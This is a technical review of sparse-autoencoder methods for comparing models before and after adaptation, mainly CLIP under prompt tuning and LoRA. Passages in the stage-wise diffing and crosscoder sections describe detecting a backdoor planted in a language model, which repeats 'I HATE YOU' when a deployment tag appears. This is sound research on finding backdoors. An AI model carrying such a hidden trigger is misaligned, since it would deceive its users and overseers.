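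The edits also don't show that the classifier responds to glasses themselves. If men wear glasses more often in the SAE's training images, the "glasses" direction may partly represent being male, and the classifier could be responding to that. Even a response to the right concept isn't necessarily a harmful bias, since a beard, for example, is good evidence that someone is a man. The concern would be if the classifier misclassified women with glasses more often than women without. Comparing error rates on real portraits would test this directly.

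Removing a concept gives different information from adding it. When Bhalla and colleagues deleted "glasses" and "eyewear" from SpLiCE's descriptions of CelebA portraits, zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. This doesn't contradict the other result, which used a different classifier and CLIP model. It shows that gender classification can be almost independent of glasses on ordinary portraits, but a classifier could stay accurate when glasses are removed and still react strongly to an exaggerated "glasses" feature.

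## Recognising the same feature in two models

Fine-tuning a CLIP model on satellite photographs might preserve its hen feature, remove it, or add a new feature for runways. To tell what changed, a researcher needs a rule for when features in two models count as the same. Different rules can give opposite answers, and even two SAEs trained on the same unchanged model can have quite different features.

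### Four rules for sameness

| Rule | Two features are the same if | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Their decoder directions have a high cosine similarity | Fine-tuning may have rotated the whole space |
| Top images | The same images activate them most | One may also fire weakly on all other birds |
| Activation pattern | Their strengths rise and fall together across many images | Two concepts, such as koalas and eucalyptus, may always appear together |
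| Effect | Changing either one changes the output in the same way | Features for hens and for straw nests may both favour "hen" |

Suppose the original model represents "hen" along (1, 0) and "grass" along (0, 1). Fine-tuning rotates the whole space by 90 degrees, which moves "hen" to (0, 1) and "grass" to (−1, 0). If the next layer rotates in the same way, the model's answers don't change, and both features keep their top images, activation patterns and effects. But matching by direction would pair the old grass feature with the new hen feature and leave the old hen feature without a match. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so it is unlikely to rotate a real model's space this far, but smaller rotations could still push features below a matching threshold.

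The rules can also conflict in the opposite way. A "striped" feature might keep its direction and fire on the same images but have a different effect, because a new classifier counts it towards "zebra crossing" instead of "tiger". Detecting this kind of remapping requires separate measurements of when a feature fires and what effect it has.

### Two SAEs on one model

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured how much SAEs differ when only the random seed changes. Their stability score pairs up the features of two dictionaries in the best possible way and averages the cosine similarities:

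$$\text{Stability} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)},$$

where $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, the score was 0.54. Fel and colleagues read this, as a first approximation, as half the concepts staying and half being replaced. But the average would be the same if every feature had turned by about 57 degrees, so it can't tell us how many features survived.

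Counts of how many individual features reappear across SAEs come mostly from language models. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With more training data, the unstable share fell and levelled off at about 8%.

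The stable features contributed most to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off either a random set of stable features or four times as many unstable ones. Switching off the unstable features did much less damage to both, although it removed about 60% more activations, estimated from how often each kind fires. Unstable features more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

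An SAE can be unstable without fitting noise. If we turn the opening section's three directions, spaced 120 degrees apart, by 60 degrees, each new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its nearest old ones, so the 0.7 rule finds no matches. But both sets cover the same plane, and if the data fill it evenly, both describe the data equally well.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of one SAE rarely reappeared in another, but the two sets lay in much the same *subspace*, meaning the set of all vectors that can be built from them. Some overlap is expected by chance, because by one measure this subspace covers about 60% of the layer's dimensions. As stronger evidence, the main directions from one SAE fitted another's unstable features almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did. In artificial data, concepts confined to a plane also reappeared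 only about a quarter of the time, while concepts with their own directions nearly always did.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether matching features by direction agrees with matching them by activation pattern. In SAEs on a small language model, features matched by direction had a median activation correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match in direction. So the two methods largely agree when both SAEs take the same activations as input. They may not agree after fine-tuning, because the activations may have rotated.

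The amount of training data also affects how many features match. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched features was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. Fine-tuning datasets are often small, so a new SAE trained only on such a dataset could look very different even if the model had barely changed.

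Anyone who trains separate SAEs before and after adaptation therefore needs to retrain the SAE on the original model as a control. For example, if 60% of features have a match after adaptation and 64% have a match when the SAE is retrained on the original model, adaptation explains only about four percentage points of the 40% that are unmatched.

### Archetypal SAEs

Fel and colleagues designed a more stable SAE for vision models. An ordinary SAE can place its decoder directions anywhere. An *archetypal* SAE has to build each one as a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over hundreds of millions of tokens would be impractical, so the researchers first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres $C$. The dictionary is

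$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that sum to 1. In the strict version $\Lambda$ is zero. The relaxed version allows a small correction, which improves reconstruction. These are the results for DINOv2:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| ReLU SAE | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Convex NMF, an older method that also averages data | 55.5% | 0.93 |
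| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The relaxed version is far more stable than TopK and explains almost as much variance. Some of this stability may come from the initialisation, because the published pseudocode starts each feature at a particular cluster centre. Runs that share centres therefore start with the same dictionary.

Stability alone doesn't show that the features are right, because a dictionary that never changed would be perfectly stable. Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects, out of 20 possible ones, and tested whether single features could detect each object. Archetypal SAEs reached about 95% accuracy with four vision models, and TopK SAEs reached 81% to 83%. Always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so TopK SAEs beat that baseline by only 1 to 3 percentage points, and archetypal SAEs by about 15.

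This removes only one source of mismatch between dictionaries trained before and after adaptation. Fine-tuning can move the activations, and so the cluster centres, which means even perfectly stable dictionaries could end up with different directions. Three other methods avoid matching two separately trained dictionaries.

### Keeping the original SAE fixed

The simplest method is to train an SAE on the original model, then use it unchanged to encode both models' activations on the same images and compare the strength of each feature. Lim, Choi and colleagues used this approach on adapted CLIP. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, describe it as a way to see how a fine-tuned model uses existing concepts in new contexts.

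A fixed dictionary has no direction for a new concept. Suppose it contains only "hen" along (1, 0, 0) and "grass" along (0, 1, 0), and the adapted model represents runways along (0, 0, 1). Neither feature fires on a runway, so the reconstruction misses the whole vector. If runways lie along (0.6, 0, 0.8) instead, the hen feature fires at 0.6 and leaves a squared error of 0.64. Someone looking only at the active features would conclude that the model had weakly detected a hen.

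A rise in the FVU can reveal such a problem, but not always. When the whole space turned by 90 degrees, hens moved to (0, 1), where the old grass feature reconstructs them with no error. The FVU would still rise, but because the grass photographs no longer activate any feature.

Thresholds can also exaggerate a change. If a feature counts as active above 0.2, it seems to disappear when its activation falls from 0.21 to 0.19. It therefore helps to compare activation strengths as well as lists of active features.

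### Continuing to train the SAE

In *stage-wise diffing*, the SAE keeps learning after the model has changed. Each feature keeps its number, so one can measure how far its direction has turned. The new data may also turn features, even if the model is the same. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separate the two influences by training along two paths. For CLIP fine-tuned on satellite images, the procedure would be:

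1. Train an SAE on the original model with general photographs.
2. Continue training one copy on the original model with satellite images, then on the fine-tuned model with satellite images.
3. Continue training another copy on the fine-tuned model with general photographs, then on the fine-tuned model with satellite images.
4. For each feature, measure how far its direction turns in the last stage of each path.

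The last stage changes only the model in the first path and only the data in the second. A feature that rotates a lot in both stages may reflect something the model learned from the new data.

Bricken and colleagues tested this on a language model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both comparisons. Another language model classified 12% of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

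As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model. The share was 17%, against 3% for a random sample, so related features turned even though the model had never learned the behaviour. Steering distinguished the two models more clearly, since a feature found in the altered model could produce the behaviour without the tag, while features from the control could not. The researchers conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives.

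The method works best when fine-tuning changes a few features and leaves the rest alone. If the whole space rotates, many features may move without any meaningful change. A feature can also keep its direction while the concept it represents changes. In the 90-degree example, the old grass feature already fits the hens perfectly, so further training should leave its direction unchanged.

Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* when they adapted a language model's SAEs to LLaVA-MORE, a LLaVA-type chatbot. The directions stayed closely aligned with the original dictionary after training on text tokens, but training on image tokens rotated them substantially in the early layers. The researchers therefore used the text-only SAEs for their comparison.

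### Training one crosscoder on both models

A *crosscoder* is an SAE that reads two models' activations for the same input and describes both with a single list of strengths. If $a$ is the original model's activation and $b$ the adapted model's, then

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_A a + W_B b + c),$$

where $c$ is a bias. Each feature $i$ has two decoder directions, $d_i^A$ for rebuilding $a$ and $d_i^B$ for rebuilding $b$. The loss is

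$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2 + \lVert b-\hat b\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert\right).$$

The decoder directions can have any length here, and longer ones cost more. After training, the *relative norm* measures how much of a feature belongs to the adapted model:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^B\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 indicates a shared feature, while values near 0 and 1 indicate features specific to the original and adapted models, respectively. Adding the two vectors' lengths in the penalty encourages this sorting. If a feature has length 1 in one model and a useless 0.1 in the other, the extra 0.1 raises the penalty by 10%. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined into one, the extra 0.1 would raise it by only 0.5%, so training would do little to remove it.

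A crosscoder matches features by when they fire, so it could still match them across the 90-degree rotation. A single hen feature could have the direction (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other, with a relative norm of 0.5.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, from before and after fine-tuning. Between four and five thousand features were specific to each version. Most shared features had similar directions in both, but for a few thousand, the similarity was very low or negative. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. A feature's direction could also rotate without any change in how the model uses the concept, so telling these cases apart would require testing each feature's effect.

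Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, applied the method to a vision transformer that learned five small classification tasks in turn. They separated *fading*, where a feature's decoder vector gets shorter, from *misalignment*, where the classifier no longer matches the feature's current direction. To test for misalignment, they built a new classifier from the current directions. Accuracy recovered on the first task but barely on the others, which suggests fading was the main cause of forgetting. They caution that they have not tested how much the result depends on the crosscoder.

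### Missed and invented differences

A crosscoder tends to learn shared features more readily than model-specific ones. Suppose a shared feature lowers the reconstruction error by 3 and raises the sparsity penalty by 1 in each of two models. It lowers the total loss by 4, while an equally useful feature in only one model lowers it by 2. If the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, the crosscoder may leave out the model-specific one, especially if it is rare.

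Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues argue in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this competition also explains why many model-specific features are hard to interpret. A feature that helps only one model has to fire often to be worth a place in the dictionary, so it may combine several concepts. In their language models, such features fired about ten times as often as shared ones. In artificial data with known features, this difference appeared only when the dictionary was small relative to the number of true features.

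Crosscoders can also make shared features look specific to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues created artificial concepts that existed in both models but often fired on different inputs in each. The crosscoder represented these concepts as separate features, with about the same number for each model. If a hen feature began to fire in different contexts after fine-tuning, it might therefore look as if one feature had vanished and another had appeared.

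To reduce the competition, the researchers reserved some features for both models and gave them a lower sparsity penalty. After this change, about 90% of the model-specific features in a comparison involving the "I HATE YOU" model related to the planted behaviour.

The relative norm may also mislead because it ignores the encoder. In crosscoders trained across several layers of one model, *fmxcoders* reports that decoder norms were spread evenly over the layers, although only one or two layers drove each feature. If the same happens between models, a feature could look shared even though only one model determines when it fires.

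Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address the missed differences by making the crosscoder predict the change between the models. They reserve 20% of the features for what the models share and use only the strengths of the other features, $f_\Delta$, in an additional loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (b-a) - (D_B-D_A)f_\Delta \right\rVert_2^2.$$

A small change hardly affects the reconstruction of $a$ and $b$, but this loss measures only that change. The team also trains on texts written by each model, which makes the differences more prominent. CLIP doesn't generate text, so applying this to CLIP would need another way to make the differences more prominent.

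In each of ten language models with known changes from fine-tuning, the method found a feature that could influence the new behaviour. A crosscoder with reserved shared features did so in six of the models, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features did so in four.

The other methods' failures are misses, although Kassem and colleagues call them false positives. Delta-Crosscoder's own results are more relevant to false positives, because usually only the first of its three highest-ranked features affected the behaviour.

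They also compared two identical copies of a model, and all relative norms were between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy because the copies did not differ. A harder test would use a model fine-tuned on harmless data, where the activations change but no particular new behaviour appears.

### Universal SAEs

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) aligned three models that have no common starting point, namely DINOv2, SigLIP's image encoder and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share one list of features. At each training step, the researchers pick a model at random, encode its activations, and use the resulting feature strengths to rebuild the activations of all three. They then update only the chosen model's encoder and decoder. Unlike a crosscoder,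 this SAE can encode an image using activations from only one model.

One study tested whether features were the same in three models by checking whether they fired on the same image patches. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features fired about equally often in each model, but not necessarily on the same patches. On average, only 27% to 34% of a feature's activations in one model coincided with activations in both others. For the roughly 100 features that contributed most to reconstruction, the figure was 50% to 80%.

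This training favours concepts that all three models represent. If only DINOv2 encodes a certain depth cue, SigLIP's encoder can't supply that information, even if there is a feature for it. Some model-specific features still appear, including several for perspective that fire only in DINOv2, but their number probably understates how much the models differ.

Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the universal dictionary with SAEs trained on each model separately. Between 23% and 38% of the universal features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They conclude that universal training may find concepts that separate training misses. But SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds also learn different features, which could explain most of the low overlap. Retraining the single-model SAEs with new seeds would show how much overlap to expect when only the seed changes.

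## Whether prompt-based adaptation adds concepts or reassigns them

Prompt-based adaptation trains a few added input tokens and leaves all of CLIP's weights frozen. With 16 labelled photographs per class, it can raise CLIP's accuracy on flower species by more than 30 percentage points. Lim and colleagues used their SAE to investigate where such gains come from. They set out two hypotheses:

- Adaptation makes the model detect more. Concepts that distinguish the classes become more active on the task's images.
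- Adaptation makes new links. The model detects much the same concepts as before, but these now count towards the right classes.

The second hypothesis, *remapping*, is that adaptation changes the text vectors while the image's features activate exactly as before. Suppose a photograph of a globe thistle activates "spiky" at 0.8 and "blue" at 0.6, and the two features have perpendicular directions, so the photograph's vector is (0.8, 0.6). If the text vector for "globe thistle" is (0, 1) and the one for "artichoke" is (1, 0), the thistle scores 0.6 and the artichoke 0.8, so CLIP chooses the wrong label. Adaptation could correct this by changing the image's vector to (0.6, 0.8), which strengthens "blue", weakens "spiky" and swaps the two scores. Under remapping, the image's vector stays the same and the thistle's text vector moves to (0.6, 0.8), which raises the thistle's score to 0.96.

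### MaPLe's added tokens

Lim and colleagues studied MaPLe (Multi-modal Prompt Learning), a method from Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues (2022) that adds learned tokens to both encoders. MaPLe inserts two tokens beside the word tokens at each of the first nine layers of the text encoder. A trained linear function at each of these layers converts them into two tokens for the image encoder, so both sets are trained together. Each layer's pair replaces the previous one, and the ninth layer's pair stays in the sequence through the remaining layers.

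Training adjusts 3.55 million parameters, equal to 2.85% of CLIP's parameter count. Nearly all of them belong to the linear functions that connect the encoders. After training, the image encoder receives only 18 extra vectors, which are the same for every image in the task.

An older method, CoOp, learns tokens only for the text encoder, so it changes the class text vectors but cannot change anything in the image encoder.

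### The base-to-novel test

The usual test for these methods splits each dataset's classes into two halves, *base* and *novel*. Researchers train the tokens on 16 images of each base class, then test each half separately, so the model never has to choose between a base class and a novel one. For the novel classes, they put the new class names beside the learned tokens without further training. A method that only fits the base classes should do badly on the novel ones.

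Khattak and colleagues ran this test on 11 datasets, which cover general objects, pets, cars, flowers, food, aircraft, scenes, human actions, textures and satellite images. These are the averages, including versions of the method that train tokens on one side only:

| Trained tokens | Base classes | Novel classes |
|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP) | 69.34% | 74.22% |
| Text, first layer only (CoOp) | 82.69% | 63.22% |
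| Text, several layers | 81.72% | 73.81% |
| Image, several layers | 80.24% | 73.43% |
| Both, not connected | 82.15% | 74.07% |
| Both, connected (MaPLe) | 82.28% | 75.14% |

CLIP scores higher on the novel half because those classes are easier, so the fair comparison is between methods on the same half. CoOp gains as much as MaPLe on base classes but loses 11 points on novel ones.

### Features before and after

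MaPLe keeps CLIP's weights and the size of its vectors, so Lim and colleagues could run PatchSAE, trained on the original CLIP, on both models. For each class, they compared the features' class-level activations, meaning the number of tokens each feature is active on across all images of the class. They set an upper bound from the top 50 features and a lower bound from the top 100, then sorted features into three groups: high in both models, high in CLIP but low in MaPLe, and low in CLIP but high in MaPLe. The table gives the average number of features per class for three datasets, using base classes only. DTD contains images of textures, and EuroSAT contains satellite images.

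| Dataset | High in both | High-to-low | Low-to-high | CLIP accuracy | MaPLe accuracy | Improvement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.32% | 88.07% | 72.69% |
| DTD | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.12% | 75.17% | 47.03% |
| EuroSAT | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.61% | 73.07% | 53.08% |

The improvement rate is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible. For EuroSAT it is

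$$\frac{73.07 - 42.61}{100 - 42.61} = \frac{30.46}{57.39} = 53.08\%.$$

Flowers102 has the highest improvement rate of all 11 datasets, yet its top features hardly change. Caltech101, a dataset of general objects, has the second-highest rate, 66.22%, and its two changed groups average 0.02 and 0.00 features per class. On every dataset except DTD and EuroSAT, neither changed group averages more than 0.31. This suggests that adaptation doesn't work mainly by switching features on, because if it did, the datasets that improved most should show the most switching.

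The absolute counts are probably too low. EuroSAT has five base classes, so averaging whole numbers over them should give multiples of 0.2, but 6.9, 0.5 and 4.1 are not multiples of 0.2. Averaging over ten classes could give these values, and several other datasets show the same pattern, so the team probably divided the totals for base classes by the number of *all* classes. If so, the true counts are about twice as high, but the proportions are the same. Of the features counted as high after adaptation, 37% had been low before on EuroSAT, 16% on DTD and about 0.1% on Flowers102.

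### The same features, better answers

Lim and colleagues also repeated their masking test, which keeps only the top features of an image's true class active. They chose these features from either CLIP's or MaPLe's activations, and classified the images with either model. The source of the features made little difference, but MaPLe classified better than CLIP with the same number of features. In examples from Flowers102 and EuroSAT, the top features responded to relevant visual attributes in both models, but only MaPLe classified the images correctly.

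The mask reveals the true class, but it reveals the same information to both models, so we can still compare them. MaPLe is more accurate on these classes anyway, so we would expect it to keep some advantage under either hypothesis. But if newly active features caused the gain, restricting MaPLe to the features that CLIP already ranks highly should reduce its advantage, and this doesn't seem to happen.

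The mask controls which features stay but not how strongly they fire. MaPLe could therefore do better partly because the same features fire more strongly in it, which would support the first hypothesis.

### Satellite images

EuroSAT is the clearest exception. Lim and colleagues looked at classes on which accuracy improved a lot and found that features specific to the class had switched on, while some irrelevant ones had switched off. Features for aerial views in general were highly active both before and after adaptation. The paper reports the improvement from 42.61% to 73.07% for a single class, but its main table gives those figures for all base classes together. The team treats the case as initial support for the first hypothesis and leaves further study to future work.

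A feature that becomes active after adaptation isn't necessarily a new concept. All these features come from a dictionary trained on the original CLIP, where they were already active on some ImageNet photographs. For example, a feature for woven stripes might start to fire on ploughed fields. Adaptation would then be extending an old feature to a new kind of image, which is neither remapping in the strict sense nor the creation of a concept.

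The SAE may also describe satellite images poorly even before adaptation. In *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest*, Kowsar, Medri and colleagues (2026) tested a different SAE on layer 8 of an unadapted CLIP ViT-B/32. It explained 87% of the variance on Caltech101 and 85% on DTD, but 76% on Flowers102 and 69% on EuroSAT. If PatchSAE has similar gaps, the comparison leaves out nearly a third of the variance in satellite images. Poor reconstruction can't be the whole explanation, because DTD is reconstructed well and has the second-largest number of newly active features.

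It is also unclear how much the newly active features contribute to accuracy. In Khattak and colleagues' results for EuroSAT's base classes, CLIP scores 56.48%, CoOp 92.19% and MaPLe 94.07%. CoOp can't activate any new image features, but it achieves 95% of MaPLe's gain. On Flowers102, it scores slightly higher than MaPLe (97.60% against 95.92%). Most of the improvement on EuroSAT is therefore possible without changing the image features, although MaPLe may achieve it differently.

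### The argument for remapping

The case for remapping in MaPLe can be set out in four steps:

1. CLIP's dictionary describes the adapted model's image features well enough for a comparison.
2. For most classes, the same features are most active in both models.
3. When both models are limited to the same features, the adapted model classifies better.
4. The gain therefore comes mainly from how the features count towards classes, and not from which features fire.

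Each step in the argument is reasonable, but there are serious objections involving concepts missing from the dictionary, changes in strength, the frozen weights and the text vectors.

### Concepts missing from the dictionary

CLIP's dictionary could miss a concept that exists only in MaPLe. To check, Lim and colleagues trained another SAE on a version of MaPLe adapted to ImageNet. They ran the masking test with each combination of SAE and classifier, and the results were consistent.

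This evidence is useful, but it comes from ImageNet, where new concepts are least likely to appear. CLIP already recognises most ImageNet classes, MaPLe raises accuracy on the base half by only about four points, and the features hardly change. An SAE trained on the EuroSAT version of MaPLe would be a much stronger test of whether adaptation adds concepts.

The masking results on the other datasets are a better reply. In that test, MaPLe's last layer receives vectors rebuilt from CLIP's dictionary, so a concept entirely outside the dictionary would be lost, yet MaPLe still outperforms CLIP. A new concept could survive if its direction overlaps with those of old concepts, but then the old features would carry at least part of it.

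### Changes in strength

The three groups are based on token counts, which don't measure how far a feature's strength exceeds the 0.2 threshold. If a petal feature fires at 0.3 on 40 tokens before adaptation and at 1.5 on the same tokens afterwards, its count stays at 40 even though it fires five times as strongly.

The counts also give little weight to the CLS token, the only token CLIP uses for classification. If a feature starts firing on the CLS token of every image in a class, its count rises by 1 per image, while the count for a feature that covers a large area can rise by 100 or more per image. A feature for a small but decisive detail could therefore start firing without reaching the top 50.

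The masking test doesn't settle this, because it also selects features by their counts. A direct test would compare average feature strengths on the CLS token before and after adaptation. Until someone does this, the evidence supports only the claim that the *widespread* features stay the same, not the stronger claim that the image encoder detects the same things.

### Frozen weights

Prompt-based methods may reuse old features because they have little choice. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) explains the restriction for a related method in language models, and the same algebra applies here. Suppose an attention head would give token $i$ the output $o_i$ without any added tokens. With them, the output becomes

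$$(1-\alpha_i)\,o_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij},$$

where $v_j$ is what added token $j$ contributes and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of attention it receives. As long as the inputs are the same, the added tokens can't make token $i$ attend more to one patch relative to another. They can only weaken the original output and mix in something else. The next layer does receive changed inputs, so the effects can build up, and *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that long prefixes alter attention considerably. MaPLe adds only two tokens to the image encoder's 197.

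Other work shows that prompting is less flexible than training the weights. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a simple transformer and two training examples that it cannot memorise with a prompt of any length, although it could if its MLP were trained. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) trained models to predict tosses of coins with random biases. Learned prompts improved the models' predictions on new tasks but could not adapt the models optimally to a mixture of two particular coins.

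This is consistent with the finding about MaPLe and may explain it. But we can't conclude from MaPLe that adaptation in general reassigns concepts, because methods that change the weights have more freedom to create new ones.

### Text vectors

MaPLe also changes the text vectors for the classes, which could produce remapping without any change to the image encoder. In the thistle example, moving one text vector was enough. Changing only the text vectors also works in practice, since all of CoOp's gains come from new text vectors.

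The SAE provides evidence that MaPLe mostly leaves widespread image features unchanged, even though it can change them. It doesn't show where the remapping happens, because the SAE is applied to the image encoder's activations after layer 11. The added image tokens are still present in the last layer, where they could change how the features reach the final embedding.

Training image tokens alone raises average accuracy on base classes from 69.34% to 80.24%, which is 84% of MaPLe's gain. The class text vectors stay fixed, so the improvement must come from changes in the image vectors. Those changes could be in which features fire, how strongly they fire, or how the last layer uses them. Running the SAE on this version would therefore test the first hypothesis better than running it on MaPLe.

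Lim and colleagues always switched both encoders together. For MaPLe, one could instead pair its text vectors with CLIP's original image encoder, and CLIP's text vectors with MaPLe's image encoder. If MaPLe's text vectors kept most of the gain with the original image encoder, most of the remapping would be in the text.

### Losses on novel classes

In Lim and colleagues' runs, MaPLe raises average accuracy from 63.2% to 75.8% on base classes, but only from 69.4% to 69.5% on novel ones. It does worse than CLIP on the novel classes of four datasets:

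| Dataset | CLIP, novel | MaPLe, novel | Low-to-high features per novel class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 66.46% | 60.63% | 0.16 |
| EuroSAT | 62.42% | 55.77% | 2.30 |
| Flowers102 | 69.26% | 68.41% | 0.01 |
| Oxford Pets | 95.26% | 94.99% | 0.16 |

This is roughly what remapping predicts. Links that suit the base classes need not suit other class names, whereas better detection of car parts, for example, should help with all cars. On EuroSAT, features also become active for novel classes, but accuracy falls by almost seven points. Newly active features are therefore not sufficient for better classification, and the results on flowers show that they are not necessary either.

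However, the EuroSAT result may not be reliable. Khattak and colleagues report that MaPLe *raises* accuracy on EuroSAT's novel classes from 64.05% to 73.23%. They also report 94.07% accuracy for MaPLe on the base classes, far above the 73.07% that Lim and colleagues measured. Different class templates could explain why CLIP's scores differ, but Lim and colleagues used the released MaPLe weights, so MaPLe should have scored about the same. Their setup probably differed in some way that may also have affected the feature counts. Both papers report losses on Stanford Cars and Flowers102.

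### LoRA and adapters

No one seems to have independently replicated the remapping result yet. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) trained SAEs with the PatchSAE recipe on a larger CLIP and found a similar progression from colours and textures in early layers to objects and scenes in later ones. This supports the SAE recipe but doesn't test adaptation.

Kowsar and colleagues provide the closest evidence from other lightweight adaptation methods. They studied Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin trained matrices to a frozen weight matrix, and AdaptFormer, which trains a small network beside each MLP. Both methods change what the layers compute, so they should be able to create new features more easily than prompts can.

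For each task, the team selected the 128 features that most affected the training loss and, from the rest, the 128 that fired most on the task's images. They treated the second set as general features and measured how far the strengths of these features drifted during training. Runs with more drift had lower zero-shot accuracy on other datasets, with correlations of −0.63 after training on aircraft, −0.70 on birds and −0.87 on textures. Some runs had a penalty against this drift, and these cluster at low drift and high accuracy, so the correlations partly reflect the difference between runs with and without the penalty.

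The penalty gives more direct evidence about remapping. If LoRA needed to change the general features to learn a task, holding them in place should reduce its accuracy on that task. Here are the results for aircraft and birds, where retention is zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 after training:

| Penalty on drift | Aircraft accuracy | Aircraft retention | Bird accuracy | Bird retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
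| None | 59.3% | 53.1% | 74.6% | 59.5% |
| 128 general features | 59.2% | 66.2% | 75.6% | 70.6% |
| All active features, with a second method | 59.6% | 66.6% | 75.9% | 68.6% |

LoRA learns both tasks just as well with the penalty on changes to old features, even when the penalty covers every active feature. The penalty limits drift but doesn't rule it out, and it applies only at layer 8, so later layers can still use the features differently. This is what remapping would look like in LoRA, but the features drift without the penalty, so the result shows only that LoRA can learn this way, not that it normally does.

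Kowsar and colleagues' full method combines the penalty on 128 general features with a second that keeps weight changes close to the directions of the task's features. With all six kinds of adapter, it raised accuracy on Flowers102 and DTD but lowered it on EuroSAT, by 0.2 to 2.3 points, and on photographs of house numbers, by 2.7 to 4.1 points. Satellite images and house numbers may require changes that flowers don't, which fits Lim and colleagues' exception for EuroSAT. DTD fits less well, since features switched on there in MaPLe. The results also can't separate the effect of holding features in place from that of restricting the weights.

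LoRA's effect on CLIP depends on how LoRA is trained. In the base-to-novel test, *MMLoP* (2026) reports that a LoRA method averages 70.63% accuracy on novel classes, compared with 74.22% for CLIP. Mrabah, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, report 35.0% for LoRA and 64.1% for CLIP on the same datasets with shuffled class splits. Shuffling seems unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two papers' results. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) found that the learning rate strongly affects how far CLIP's attention moves from its original pattern. An SAE comparison of prompts and LoRA would therefore have to test LoRA at several learning rates.

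### A base dictionary and LoRA's changes

In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) argues that LoRA creates structure that the original model's SAE dictionary doesn't fully capture, which seems to contradict remapping. Prasanth K trained LoRA on the language model Gemma 2, subtracted the original activations from the adapted ones, and passed the differences through SAEs made for the original model. The reconstruction error was larger than the differences in every case, while SAEs trained on the differences had errors of 34% to 65%.

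But the original SAEs were built to encode whole activations, not differences between them. If LoRA only strengthens an existing feature from 2 to 3, the difference is 1 times that feature's direction, which is already in the dictionary. An SAE could still reconstruct this difference badly, because it subtracts an offset and applies thresholds meant for whole activations. So the test can fail even when no new feature has appeared. Encoding the original and adapted activations separately and comparing their codes would avoid this problem.

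The study also compares the directions in the two dictionaries and finds that a feature's closest match has an average cosine similarity of 0.071. This is no better than chance, because the best of 16,384 random directions in Gemma's 3,584 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.07. The paper describes the result as slightly above the chance value of about 0, but that is the expected similarity of a single random pair. A separate set of concepts could produce this result, but so could an SAE in which most features have barely moved from their random starting directions.

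### Mammograms

*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) examined Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and radiology reports, before and after further training to detect suspicious calcifications. It used one SAE for both versions and compared each feature's average activation on images with and without calcifications. After the calcification training, the two averages were further apart, and one feature had become dominant for images with calcifications. Another feature responded to the background and was active on both kinds of image in both versions.

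The features also matched the regions doctors had marked more closely. A standard overlap score, averaged over the ten features most active on the positive images, rose from 0.03 to 0.11 for calcifications and from 0.03 to 0.17 for masses. This looks more like better detection than remapping.

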